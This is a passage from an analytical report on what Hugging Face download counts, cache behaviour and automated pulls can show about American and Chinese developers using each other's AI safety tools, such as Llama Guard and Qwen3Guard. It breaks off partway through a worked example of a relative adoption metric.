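# What Hugging Face downloads, model trees and GitHub forks can show about the use of AI safety tools across borders

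## The question, and what a public counter would have to show

An AI safety tool is a model, dataset or code library for testing, filtering, monitoring or interpreting AI systems. Many makers, including American and Chinese organisations, publish their tools openly, so anyone can download and use them. The platforms that host these tools display counters for downloads, bookmarks, copies and derived models. People who want to know whether Chinese developers use American safety tools, or whether American developers use Chinese ones, usually start with these counters because they are free to read and companies rarely publish a list of what they run.

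These people want to know about uptake, the actual use of a tool by an organisation. A download counter measures requests for files. The number of requests can differ from the number of users by a factor of ten without any sign of this in the public count.

### The tools and the platforms

| Kind of tool | What it does | American example | Chinese example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe | Llama Guard (Meta) | Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) |
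| Jailbreak classifier | Flags prompts that try to get round a model's safety training | Prompt Guard (Meta) | None widely known; Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category |
| Test dataset | Supplies questions or prompts for measuring a model's behaviour | HarmBench (Center for AI Safety) | SafetyBench (Tsinghua University) |
| Evaluation library | Runs tests on a model and scores the answers | garak (NVIDIA) | OpenCompass (Shanghai AI Laboratory), a general library that can run safety tests |
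| Interpretability tool | Helps researchers examine what happens inside a model | NNsight (Northeastern University) | Llama Scope (Fudan University) |

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test of Arabic language models, describes two versions of the guard model Qwen3Guard. The generative version reads a user's prompt or a model's answer and writes out a label (safe, unsafe or controversial), a category of harm and, for answers, whether the model refused. The streaming version gives a label after every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step, so an operator could stop a bad answer halfway. The operator also has to decide how to treat "controversial" cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which treats them as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. Each version comes in three sizes, and Alibaba gives all six models their own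 pages on Hugging Face, so a total download figure for Qwen3Guard is the sum of six counters.

Hugging Face is an American company whose site hosts models and datasets. It reported 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in its *State of Open Source* post for spring 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026). About half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the top 200 models took 49.6% of all downloads. For a tool with a few hundred downloads, repeated downloads by one company's test servers can greatly change the count.

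GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts code. It shows stars, which are bookmarks, and forks, which are copies under another account that keep a link to the original. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is where Python's standard installer fetches libraries such as garak. It publishes download logs as data but doesn't show a count on a library's page. ModelScope is Alibaba's platform for models and datasets, the nearest Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face. Each platform has its own rule for what it counts. For a model, Hugging Face counts requests for particular files, by default config.json. Alibaba publishes Qwen3Guard on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, but adding the two counts doesn't give the number of users, because one team may download from both.

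### Why anyone asks

Interest in the use of safety tools between the United States and China comes mostly from policy, where several writers propose them as something rivals could share. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, argue that the two countries can discuss content filters and similar external tools without exposing how their models work inside. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wants channels that strengthen each side's safety work even if the two never sign a binding agreement. On the Chinese side, AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference describes an action plan that includes shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, see more difficulty in cooperating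 on shared infrastructure and evaluations than on verification or common protocols, though they think high-level testing frameworks such as Britain's Inspect would probably not expose sensitive information. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the case against easy sharing, which is that safety research sometimes advances capability; findings from interpretability have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. The value of sharing or restricting these tools depends on how much they are already used across the border. If Chinese developers already run Meta's filters, an official exchange of filters adds little and a restriction comes late. Publishing more filters would also achieve little if developers download them but never run them.

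### Whose country a figure describes

A claim about cross-border use involves the maker's country, where the organisation that published the tool has its headquarters, and the user's country, where the person or organisation using it is. Published figures usually give the maker's country. The best-known example comes from a Hugging Face post, which reports that 41% of downloads over the past year went to Chinese models. That figure covers models made by Chinese organisations, and the people downloading them could be anywhere. The post describes it as "China surpassing the U.S. in monthly downloads", which a hurried reader could easily take for a statement about Chinese users.

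They may even be mostly outside China. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), point out that China bans Hugging Face, yet Chinese models make up 41% of downloads from it. But Hugging Face also reports in a post that models and datasets are typically most used in the regions that develop them, which is hard to reconcile with the ban. Either China is an exception to that pattern, or many Chinese requests get past the ban. The post supports the regional claim with a chart but doesn't explain how the company located its users, so it can't show which explanation is right.

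Even the developer's country is often missing. Over the past four years, about half of all Hugging Face downloads were of models from individuals or from scattered groups with no clear home country.

### Five degrees of uptake

"Use" can mean anything from downloading a tool once to running it as a filter on every message in a commercial chatbot. Five degrees of use are worth separating because they leave very different traces.

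*Fetched* means that an organisation, or a program on its servers, has requested the files. Download counts measure this degree of use directly, but they don't identify who made the requests. Hugging Face warns that automated systems inflate the counts of small models. These systems include continuous integration software, which rebuilds and retests a program whenever somebody changes it. Many safety classifiers are small (Qwen3Guard starts at 0.6 billion parameters), so the warning applies particularly to them.

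*Tried* means that somebody ran the tool on a few inputs and looked at the results. This usually leaves no public record. Someone who hits a bug may report it on GitHub, from an account that may or may not list an employer and location. Someone who quickly finds the tool useless usually stops using it without posting anything.

The best documented degree of use is *used in research*, because researchers name the tools they use. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares Alibaba's model with Llama Guard 3 and 4 from Meta, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, ShieldGemma from Google and a Nemotron guard model from NVIDIA, all American developers. A Chinese developer's paper therefore identifies the American tools in its tests, down to the model size, which is far more detail than any download counter gives. This doesn't quite prove that the team ran every model, since researchers sometimes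 copy a baseline score from an earlier paper.

A tool's inclusion in a comparison also doesn't mean that anyone adopted it. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) scores guard models across a range of languages and gives Llama Guard 4 an average of 63.3, against 86.8 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in loose mode. If whoever produced the 63.3 downloaded Llama Guard 4 from Hugging Face, that download counted the same as one by a company that later deployed the model for its customers.

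Some papers depend more heavily on these tools. *SalamahBench* runs the 8-billion-parameter generative Qwen3Guard throughout, and *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a paper on medical models, uses Qwen3Guard to assess whether answers are safe. Both papers measure safety with a Chinese tool, so their results are only as reliable as its classifications. Someone has to look up each paper's author affiliations to determine which country's use it documents. Government bodies occasionally leave similar records. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, mention a pilot test in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

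Outsiders can see that a tool was *used in developing a model* when the developer publishes a technical report that describes its safety tests. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open model from Abu Dhabi, describes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful answers out of a model) with 72 datasets and 200 samples from each. The public counters may show almost no sign of this extensive use, because a team that downloads each dataset once and stores it can rerun all the tests on every new version of its model without another request. If the K2-V2 team had worked this way and published no report, outsiders would have seen at most 72 anonymous downloads, one per dataset, mixed in with everyone else's.

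*Used in a deployed product* is the degree that would matter most for the policy argument, and it is the hardest to observe. A company can copy a guard model to its own servers once and then run it on millions of messages without contacting Hugging Face again. There is some evidence outside the counters. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires the words "Built with Llama" on or around products that contain them, and vendors sometimes name their filters in technical documentation. But a company can often avoid disclosing that it uses a foreign component, and companies on both sides of this border have commercial and political reasons to do so.

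### Taking the download count apart

The gap between users and downloads has a simple arithmetic form. For any tool and any period, say a month,

D = Σ_c U_c × r_c × v_c

where the sum runs over countries c. D is the download count, meaning the number of downloads that the platform adds over the period. U_c is the number of organisations in country c that use the tool, with a person working alone as an organisation of one. r_c is the average number of requests that each of them makes, including only requests of the kind that the platform's rule counts. A company whose servers fetch the model afresh at every restart might make thousands, and a lab that saved a copy last year makes none. v_c is the share of all those requests that reaches the counter. The rest go elsewhere, for instance to a mirror, a server that passes on or stores copies of another platform's files.

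The equation is true by definition and requires no assumption about how people behave. It shows how many quantities are multiplied and added to produce a single published figure. With two countries, there are six unknowns and one observation.

Here are two worlds that produce the same observation.

| | Organisations (U) | Requests each (r) | Share counted (v) | Downloads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
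| United States, both worlds | 100 | 200 | 0.9 | 18,000 |
| China, World A | 100 | 200 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| China, World B | 10 | 200 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

In World A, as many Chinese organisations as American ones use the tool, but nine in ten of the Chinese organisations' requests go to a mirror or some other source. In World B, only ten Chinese organisations use it, and all their requests reach the counter. The tool's page shows 20,000 downloads in both cases, even though World A has ten times as many Chinese organisations using the tool.

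Even if Hugging Face published a perfect breakdown of downloads by user's country, it wouldn't distinguish World A from World B, because it would show 18,000 American and 2,000 Chinese downloads in both. A reader who took that for a ratio of users would conclude that Chinese use is a ninth of American use. That is about right in World B, where the true figure is a tenth, but badly wrong in World A, where the two are equal.

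Trends are open to the same error. Suppose World B is January and World A is December of the same year. Chinese users have grown from 10 to 100, but the monthly count is unchanged because most of their requests have moved to a mirror. Comparing two dates cancels the unknowns only if r and v stayed constant in between, and v is likely to change whenever a government blocks a site or a new mirror opens.

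The equation can also be used to estimate the number of users from the download count. If D_c is the part of the count that comes from country c, then U_c = D_c / (r_c × v_c), and rough limits on r and v give limits on the number of users. Suppose 2,000 downloads are known to come from China, each organisation makes between 20 and 200 requests, and between a tenth and all of those requests reach the counter. The number of Chinese users then lies between 10 and 1,000. The range is this wide because the two tenfold uncertainties multiply, so better information about r or v would narrow it much more than a more exact download figure.

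Even a reliable value for U_c would not show what those organisations do with the tool. A university group that ran it once for a comparison table and a bank that runs it on every customer message would each add one to U_c.

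## Reading a Hugging Face download count

The number of requests per organisation, r_c in the equation for D, depends on what Hugging Face counts as a download, which differs for models and datasets.

### The rule for models

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, often fill several large files. The folder usually also contains config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company's servers count only requests for certain files, so that fetching a model split into twenty files doesn't add twenty downloads. The documentation calls these query files, and this report calls them counted files.

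Hugging Face adds one download to a model's count each time its server receives a request for one of that model's counted files. This can be a GET request, which retrieves the file itself, or a HEAD request, which retrieves only details such as the file's size and version. A HEAD request therefore counts as a download even though it transfers none of the file's content. The server doesn't check whether the same user made a request a minute earlier, or whether the user went on to fetch the weights.

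Which files count depends on the format of the model and on the library, the software package, that the model's page names.

| Kind of model | Counted files | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No library named | config.json by default; also config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml | Fetching only the weights adds nothing |
| Library with its own rule | Whatever the rule specifies; for NVIDIA's NeMo, every file ending in .nemo | Two models can have different counted files |
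| GGUF, a single-file format popular for running models on personal computers | Every GGUF file | Copying a folder with ten GGUF files adds ten |
| Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators | model_index.json, and weights files in the top folder | Weights in subfolders add nothing |

Each GGUF file holds a complete model, and publishers often offer one model at several levels of compression. Hugging Face accepts some double counting of these files because most people download only one. The diffusers rule can leave safety tools uncounted. Early releases of the image generator Stable Diffusion kept a safety checker (a classifier) in a subfolder, so people who downloaded the generator also received the checker, but Hugging Face counted a download only for the generator.

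The general rule for counting downloads appears to have been stable. The documentation from October 2024 agrees on the main points with a user's summary of it from June 2026, posted in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. The rules for individual libraries can change more easily, because most of them are public code and anyone can propose an addition. When a library's rule changes, the download counts of its models can jump or drop even if their use stays the same.

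### Models that show no downloads

A model without a file that Hugging Face counts can have many users and still show zero downloads. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher reports that people were fetching a model through a direct link or Hugging Face's Python library, and the counter registered neither. The publisher then added an unrelated config.yaml, and requests for that file did count.

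A model's download count can stay at zero even when its folder contains the right file. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a publisher reports that two models had shown zero since July, although both folders contained config.json and the loading script fetched it. Hugging Face's support staff traced the problem to a "colpali" tag on the models' pages, and the counts appeared once the publisher removed it. The tag had probably assigned the models to a library for which Hugging Face counts requests for a different file.

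A download count of zero is weak evidence about use until someone has checked the model's files and tags, which are public. This check matters most for interpretability tools, because researchers often publish their weights in custom formats. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard both use the standard format of Hugging Face's transformers library, with config.json as the counted file, so at least this source of error doesn't distort a comparison between them.

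### What a model already on disk adds

Most Python programs fetch models through Hugging Face's huggingface_hub library, which saves the files in a cache folder on the user's disk. According to one of the replies about the two models with zero downloads, loading a model from the cache doesn't add to its download count.

Loading a model from a local cache can still add to its Hugging Face download count. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the function hf_hub_download contacts the server even when the latest version of a file is already in the cache, to check for a newer one. *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that the function sends a HEAD request for the file's details before using the saved copy. If the file is config.json, that request counts as a download under Hugging Face's rule for models.

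An older case supports part of this. jodiak reported in *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?* that a private model they had uploaded and never used showed about 11 downloads. A Hugging Face employee confirmed that the company's own hosted service was loading the model with from_pretrained, the usual loading command, and that each load raised the counter. He hoped to exclude such loads. He didn't say whether the service was reading from a cache. Any publisher could test whether cached loads count by loading a small model of their own from the cache fifty times and watching the counter.

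Take two labs that use the same guard model for a month. Lab A has the model in its cache and starts 64 processes every day to label a large batch of chatbot answers in parallel. Each process asks for config.json once as it starts. Over 30 days that makes

64 × 30 = 1,920 downloads.

At Lab B, one engineer fetches the files once with a plain download tool and puts them on an internal server, where 500 engineers use them. Lab B adds one download. (With huggingface_hub it might add two, since a first fetch sends a HEAD request and then a GET.)

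The page shows 1,921 downloads for two organisations. If Lab A is American and Lab B is Chinese, 99.9% of them would be American in a perfect breakdown by country, though the Chinese lab may well have more people using the model.

Lab A's number depends on small technical choices:

| How each of Lab A's processes loads the model | Requests for config.json per start | Downloads in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
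| From the cache, default settings | One HEAD | 1,920 |
| From an empty cache, as on a freshly created machine | One HEAD and one GET | Up to 3,840 |
| From the cache, with the setting HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 | None | 0 |
| From the cache, asking for one exact version by its commit hash | None | 0 |

A commit hash identifies one exact version of the files, so when a program requests a model by its commit hash, huggingface_hub loads the saved copy without checking the server. Companies have good reason to fix the version of a filter in a commercial product, because an unexpected update could change which messages it blocks. Some of the heaviest users of a guard model may therefore add nothing to its download count for months once they have a saved copy.

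Software updates can change the count too. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Sandboxes, faster downloads, and a rebuilt CLI* announced version 1.22.0 of huggingface_hub, which changes snapshot_download, the function that fetches a model's whole folder. When the current version of the model is already in the cache, the function now makes a single call to check the version instead of sending a separate request about each file. That call doesn't request config.json, so under the rule for models it should add no download. A program that requests config.json by itself with default settings, as in Lab A, still sends a HEAD request for it. But as teams that use snapshot_download upgrade, the counts of their models could fall with no change in use, which would make a comparison between early and late 2026 misleading.

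### The rule for datasets

Hugging Face uses a different rule to count downloads of test datasets such as HarmBench and SafetyBench. Its *Datasets Download Stats* defines one download as all the files a user fetches from a dataset within five minutes. It identifies the user by IP address, which can represent a single device or a whole office network. GET and HEAD requests also both count here, but the server merges them.

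If Lab A used a test dataset in the same way as the guard model, the dataset would gain 30 downloads in the month, compared with 1,920 for the model. Lab A's 64 processes start together behind one IP address, so Hugging Face counts their requests for the dataset as one download a day. If Lab A instead rented 64 cloud machines, each with its own IP address, the dataset would also gain 1,920 downloads.

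The count can also be too low. If 500 engineers in one office fetched a dataset within the same five minutes, they would add only one download. But a large dataset can take an hour to download, and Hugging Face doesn't explain whether a new five-minute window opens while files are still arriving. If it does, one person's download could count as twelve.

It is therefore not useful to compare the download count of a test dataset with that of a guard model. HarmBench could have half as many downloads as Llama Guard and still have many times as many users.

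Comparing a dataset's download count with its own past counts is safer, but only back to September 2024. Before then, Hugging Face counted calls to load_dataset, the loading command in its Python library for datasets, excluding calls from its own automated tests on GitHub. It did not count downloads made through the website or with an ordinary download tool. It did count load_dataset calls for datasets where it hosted only a script that loaded the data from somewhere else.

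The rule change would have raised the count for a dataset whose users mostly clicked a link on the website. It would have lowered the count for one whose users ran load_dataset in many parallel processes, because 64 calls from one address used to add 64 downloads and now add one. The all-time total for a dataset older than the change, such as SafetyBench from 2023, may mix counts made under both rules, since Hugging Face doesn't state whether it recalculated earlier figures. A chart that runs across September 2024 without a break is not good evidence that interest in a dataset rose or fell that month.

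Hugging Face's *HF Data for Research* recommends download counts for studying global trends, following adoption over time and making relative comparisons, but warns that they are less reliable for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite, a member of the company's research-data group, explains that cache use, virtual machines that change IP address, VPNs and the removal of spam all affect the counts. An unusual folder layout also affects them, such as one that packs an adapter (a small add-on to a model) together with the base model. The post recommends treating counts as a noisy variable and accounting for the noise when presenting results.

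This advice suits studies of thousands of models, where one lab's settings make little difference to the overall pattern. A claim about cross-border use of safety tools usually rests on a handful of models, and one lab like Lab A could account for most of any small model's downloads. The advice supports little more here than comparing two guard models of similar size, in the same format and over the same month, and even then a twofold difference may come from one busy user.

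### The last 30 days and all time

Hugging Face keeps two download counts for each model, a total and a count for roughly the last month. The model's page shows the monthly count. Programs that query Hugging Face's API, its interface for software, receive the same 30-day count in a field called "downloads", which many people take to mean the total. In the forum thread *Model download statistics*, an academic collecting daily figures asks how the total for OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper small could have fallen between two days. The answer was that the field covers only the last 30 days.

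A 30-day figure changes each day by the difference between the day that enters the window and the day that leaves it:

W_t − W_(t−1) = d_t − d_(t−30)

Here W_t is the 30-day figure on day t and d_t is the number of downloads on that day. Suppose a guard model gets a steady 50 downloads a day, so its page shows 1,500. On 1 March a test run adds 1,920 downloads. The page shows 3,420 through 30 March and drops back to 1,500 on 31 March. A reader who checked on both days would see the count fall by more than half overnight, although nobody had stopped using the model.

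The all-time total is a separate field, downloadsAllTime. In a reply to *I tried querying downloads_all_time for some models using HF API Model Info*, staff explained that the API returns this field only when the user requests it with the "expand" parameter. A table of downloads collected from the API may therefore hold 30-day figures under a heading such as "total downloads". A reader who compares two published numbers without checking which period each covers may be comparing one tool's 30-day count with another's all-time total.

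Outsiders can't look up how many downloads a model had on a given day last year. They have to save the all-time total regularly and subtract each figure from the next, which works only if the total never goes down.

All-time download totals fell for several models in June 2026. A user who had been saving the totals every day reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that the figure for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 19,704,972 on 8 June to 18,001,904 on 13 June, or 8.6%. Over the same five days, the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 3.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4%. People presumably kept downloading these models, so Hugging Face must have subtracted more than the net fall. A staff member called it a known issue that the team was working on, but didn't give a cause. Removing spam from past counts, one of the factors in yjernite's list, would produce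 a drop like this, but so would a fault in the software that adds up the totals.

All three examples are Chinese models. The user didn't report any American ones, so we can't tell whether the revision shifted the balance between the two countries or lowered everyone's totals alike. Either way, a claim that rests on a lead of 5 or 10% in all-time downloads isn't safe.

One reply suggests recording a fall in the total as a revision and leaving that day's downloads blank. This is better than entering a negative number or a zero, but it misses removals smaller than the day's new downloads. If a model gains 10,000 downloads on a day when Hugging Face removes 6,000 old ones, the total rises by 4,000 and looks normal. The counters have also stopped at times, so a flat stretch in a chart can be the result of a fault. According to the same reply, staff acknowledged in June 2025 that a bug had affected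 updates to both the 30-day and all-time figures.

### What publishers can see

Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a dashboard that gives paying organisations a file of daily downloads for each of their models and datasets. If Meta or Alibaba released this file for its guard models, outsiders would have the daily history they now lack, including any sudden jumps. But the file doesn't merge repeated downloads by the same user, so Lab A would still count as 64 downloads a day.

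To count users, a publisher needs an add-on to Hugging Face's Enterprise Plus plan, which supplies a log with one line for each download-related request. A line gives:

- the time, the model or dataset, and the type of request, such as GET or HEAD
- a scrambled code for the user's account or, if the user hasn't logged in, for the IP address
- a country, and a region or city
- the user agent, a short text in which a program identifies itself

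The publisher of the guard model could use such a log to see that Lab A's 1,920 requests were all HEAD requests and came from one address or account. It could then replace the figure of 1,921 downloads with an estimate of two users and the country of each. The 500 engineers at Lab B would still not appear in the log, because they use a private copy. Even so, a summary of these logs would be far better evidence of cross-border uptake than any public counter.

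A company that uses other people's models gets much less detail about its own downloads. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes a page where administrators can see how much data each member of their organisation has downloaded and when they last did so. The page doesn't record which models or files they downloaded, and Hugging Face keeps the underlying data for only 90 days. Administrators couldn't use it to find out whether staff had ever downloaded Llama Guard, and would have to search the company's own servers and code instead.

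## Correcting for automated pulls and repeated requests

Lab A sends far more requests than we would expect from one organisation, but its staff chose the guard model and use its outputs. Many other requests on Hugging Face are automated pulls, which software makes without anyone deciding to use the model. Two research teams have published methods for removing these requests or limiting their effect. Both teams studied the most popular models, and their methods work much less well for safety tools.

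### Where automated pulls come from

vLLM is a widely used program for running language models on servers. When a programmer proposes a change to it, the project's machines test the new version, and many of the tests load a model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta published in 2022. vLLM's tests download it automatically, although hardly anyone uses it.

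Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, describes hundreds of test runs a day, each with hundreds of jobs. Suppose the true numbers are at the low end, 200 runs of 200 jobs, and one job in ten requests OPT-125M's config.json once. That makes

200 × 200 × 0.1 = 4,000 downloads a day,

or 120,000 a month, from a single software project.

Luu also explains that each of vLLM's clusters (groups of linked machines) downloads a model's weights once to shared storage, and every job reads them from there. This saves a lot of traffic but may not lower the download count, because the jobs may still check for a newer config.json before they load the model, and Hugging Face would count every check.

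An even clearer case is Hugging Face's *tiny-random-OPTForCausalLM*, a model in the account the company uses for internal testing. Its weights are random, so it can't write sensible text, yet its page has shown 316,506 downloads in one month and no likes.

Small models attract most of this traffic. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because automated tests load it more often. They also suspect that small models of an unusual design get extra downloads because testers use one model to represent the whole design. Guard models are often small and some have unusual designs, so their counts could be inflated for both reasons.

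Coding agents, programs that write and run code on a user's instructions, are a newer source of automated requests. Hugging Face called AI agents "a major force on the Hub" in a post announcing its summer 2026 report on open models, as reproduced by the aggregator traeai. The company also publishes monthly figures on which agents contact its site. In May 2026, the command-line version of the agent Cursor made 15.4% of agent requests and had 7.0% of the logged-in users, while Google's Antigravity made 1.7% of requests and had 6.8% of the users. Cursor's command-line version therefore made about nine times as many requests per logged-in user as Antigravity. A guard model popular with Cursor users could gain many more downloads than one popular with the same number of Antigravity users.

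These figures can't be used to correct a download count because Hugging Face publishes only each agent's share of the requests, which include searches and uploads as well as downloads. The shares are also unreliable. Claude Code fell from 67.8% of agent traffic in April to 6.4% in May, but much of that fall may be a labelling problem. Hugging Face warns that the April figures reflect the introduction of its labels, and in May about 60% of the requests came from agents it couldn't name. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, cites the fall when it describes "a market with no incumbent".

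It is also hard to decide which agent requests to remove. If an agent picks Llama Guard while building a chatbot and the chatbot goes on to use it, the use is real even though no person chose the model. A company that filters messages with a guard model may also have servers that load it automatically at every restart, and on a download counter these requests look like those from a test pipeline. Removing all regular automatic requests would therefore remove some of the deployed use that people most want to find.

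### How concentrated downloads are

According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of all downloads. Only one model is in the top 25 by both downloads and likes. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into numbers for search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and 5,156 likes.

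Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of the group's downloads and the top 100 had 53.4%. It lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with 255.4 million downloads. This is probably a 30-day figure, since the model's 1.55 billion downloads over seven months average about 221 million a month.

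Longpre and colleagues attribute 49.6% of all downloads to 2,875 models, which they collected by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Hugging Face's spring 2026 post gives a better-known version of this figure, with the same percentage for only the top 200 models. Hugging Face seems to have mistaken the weekly number for the total. If so, downloads were much less concentrated than its post suggests.

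Longpre and colleagues count 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models over five years, after removing repeated requests. One small model reached 70% of that total on the public counter in seven months. Growth in traffic since their data ended in August 2025 is unlikely to explain such a gap alone, so most of the requests behind the largest public counts are probably repeats.

### One download per user per day

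Longpre and colleagues count at most one download of a model per user per day. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes this as Hugging Face's rule for removing duplicates. The rule applies to internal data that the company shared with the researchers, several of whom work there, not to the download count on a model's page.

Under this rule, Lab A's 1,920 monthly downloads become 30, provided Hugging Face recognises its 64 processes as one user. Lab B still has one download, so Lab A's count is still 30 times as large, down from 1,920 times.

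The rule also gives a range for the number of users behind a download count. A user can add at most 30 downloads in a 30-day month, so a monthly count of 6,000 means between 200 and 6,000 users. Without the rule, a single lab could account for all 6,000 downloads.

A user isn't always an organisation, though. If Hugging Face uses IP addresses to identify people who haven't logged in, this rule miscounts rented machines and shared offices just as the dataset rule does. It is still the best correction discussed here, because it removes repeats without assuming which models matter.

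Its main drawback is that outsiders can't apply it to a public count, which has no information about individual users. They can instead use the weekly figures that Longpre and colleagues released, which run from June 2020 to August 2025. These should cover the main Llama Guard models, but they can't be used to compare those models with Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba published in September 2025.

### Dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads

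Longpre and colleagues also leave out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, to exclude models that hardly anyone but the developer uses and some repetitive automatic traffic. This removes more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads, so it makes little difference to a study of market shares.

Interpretability tools can easily fall below this limit. Suppose six labs use a tool every day for a month and then finish their project. With one download per user per day, the tool has

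6 × 30 = 180 downloads

and disappears from the data. If five of the labs were American and the tool was Chinese, the filter would have removed exactly the kind of use that someone studying cross-border uptake hopes to find.

How a publisher organises a release also affects the count. Interpretability researchers often train a separate small model for each layer of a language model. If they put 32 of these on 32 pages and each page gets 150 downloads, none of the 4,800 downloads are counted, though all of them would be if the models shared a single page.

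The limit does little against automated pulls. On the public counter, Lab A alone would take a model past 200 in four days.

Applying the 200-download limit to other data is also risky, because a tool could meet it in one dataset but not in another. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025. A year later, The AI Wire reports, 85.6% of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200, which leaves about 426,000 with at least that many. The number of models with at least 200 lifetime downloads shouldn't halve in a year, so the two figures must rest on different counts.

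For a claim about a particular safety tool, it is better to keep the small numbers and investigate who generated them. Papers that cite the tool may identify several of the users.

### Counting only a model's first year

Longpre and colleagues noticed that models from before 2023 have a surprisingly large share of raw downloads, which they attribute to outdated software that keeps loading models nobody really uses. To correct for this, they use a Rolling Window Filter, which counts a download only if it comes within a year of the model's creation. They argue that a better or more efficient version usually appears well within that year.

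The later version of the paper repeats the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. In both cases downloads became less concentrated at first and more concentrated again in 2025, so that finding doesn't depend on the one-year limit. With no limit, however, old search and image-recognition models had far too much weight.

The argument about better versions doesn't hold for a model that researchers use as a judge. HarmBench, for example, includes a classifier for judging whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded. Comparing a new attack with earlier ones is only fair if the same classifier scores them all, so researchers have good reason to keep using an old one after better ones appear.

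| Tool | Published | Filter stops counting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench's classifier | February 2024 | February 2025 |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | July 2025 |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard | September 2025 | September 2026 |

Applying this filter to downloads from June 2026 would leave none for Llama Guard 4 and a full month's worth for Qwen3Guard. Developers would seem to have abandoned Meta's tool for Alibaba's, when the only certain difference is that Meta's is five months older.

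The filter can also remove downloads when other evidence confirms that the tool was used. If Alibaba's team downloaded Llama Guard 3 after July 2025 for the comparison in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the filter would remove that download.

It is fairer to compare tools at the same age, such as over their first six months after release. This leaves out later use of an old judge model, which needs its own figure.

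### Removing spikes

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models and use a statistical rule to remove sudden jumps in daily downloads. The rule uses the interquartile range, the distance between the value that a quarter of the days fall below (Q1) and the value that three quarters fall below (Q3). In its usual form, a day is an outlier if its count is higher than

Q3 + 2.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

Suppose a guard model has these daily downloads over 11 days:

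48, 55, 42, 50, 1,970, 45, 58, 52, 38, 55, 45

In order of size, the daily download counts are 38, 42, 45, 45, 48, 50, 52, 55, 55, 58 and 1,970. Q1 is 45 and Q3 is 55, so the interquartile range is 10 and the limit is 55 + 2.5 × 10 = 80. The day with 1,970 downloads is therefore an outlier. Lambert and Brand don't specify what value they substitute for an outlier. If they used the median, 50, the total would fall from 2,458 to 538.

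This works well for a single burst from a test run, but it doesn't catch Lab A's 64 downloads a day. Adding 64 to each day's count also raises Q1, Q3 and the limit by 64, so none of Lab A's requests stand out. The method misses regular test pipelines for the same reason.

The rule can also remove real use from the data. If 90 organisations try the guard model the day after a widely reported jailbreak, that day's count might reach 140, and the rule would remove it.

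The rule doesn't work for rarely used tools. If a tool gets downloads on only one day in five, Q1, Q3 and the limit are all zero. Every day with a download then counts as an outlier, and the corrected total is zero. Lambert and Brand wouldn't have this problem with popular language models, but anyone who applies their rule to an interpretability tool could.

In their own series, they filtered the data up to 10 July 2025 but added unfiltered monthly increases from August. By their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July, at almost the same time as this change in method. The Chinese lead then grew from 23 million to 428 million by March 2026, which is probably too much for leftover spikes to explain. But growth rates from before and after that summer aren't comparable.

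### Comparing a model with its peers

Lambert and Brand also propose a Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, which compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D(m, t) is the total number of downloads of model m by day t after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest total at the same age among leading models in size class b. Lambert and Brand calculate the ratio for seven size classes at seven ages from 7 to 365 days. They use the tenth-highest total because one exceptionally popular model can raise an average about tenfold. The tenth-highest total can fall at later ages because fewer models have a long enough history. When it does, they keep the earlier, higher total.

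Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest total in its class, 1 to 5 billion parameters, was 500,000 at that age. Its score is therefore

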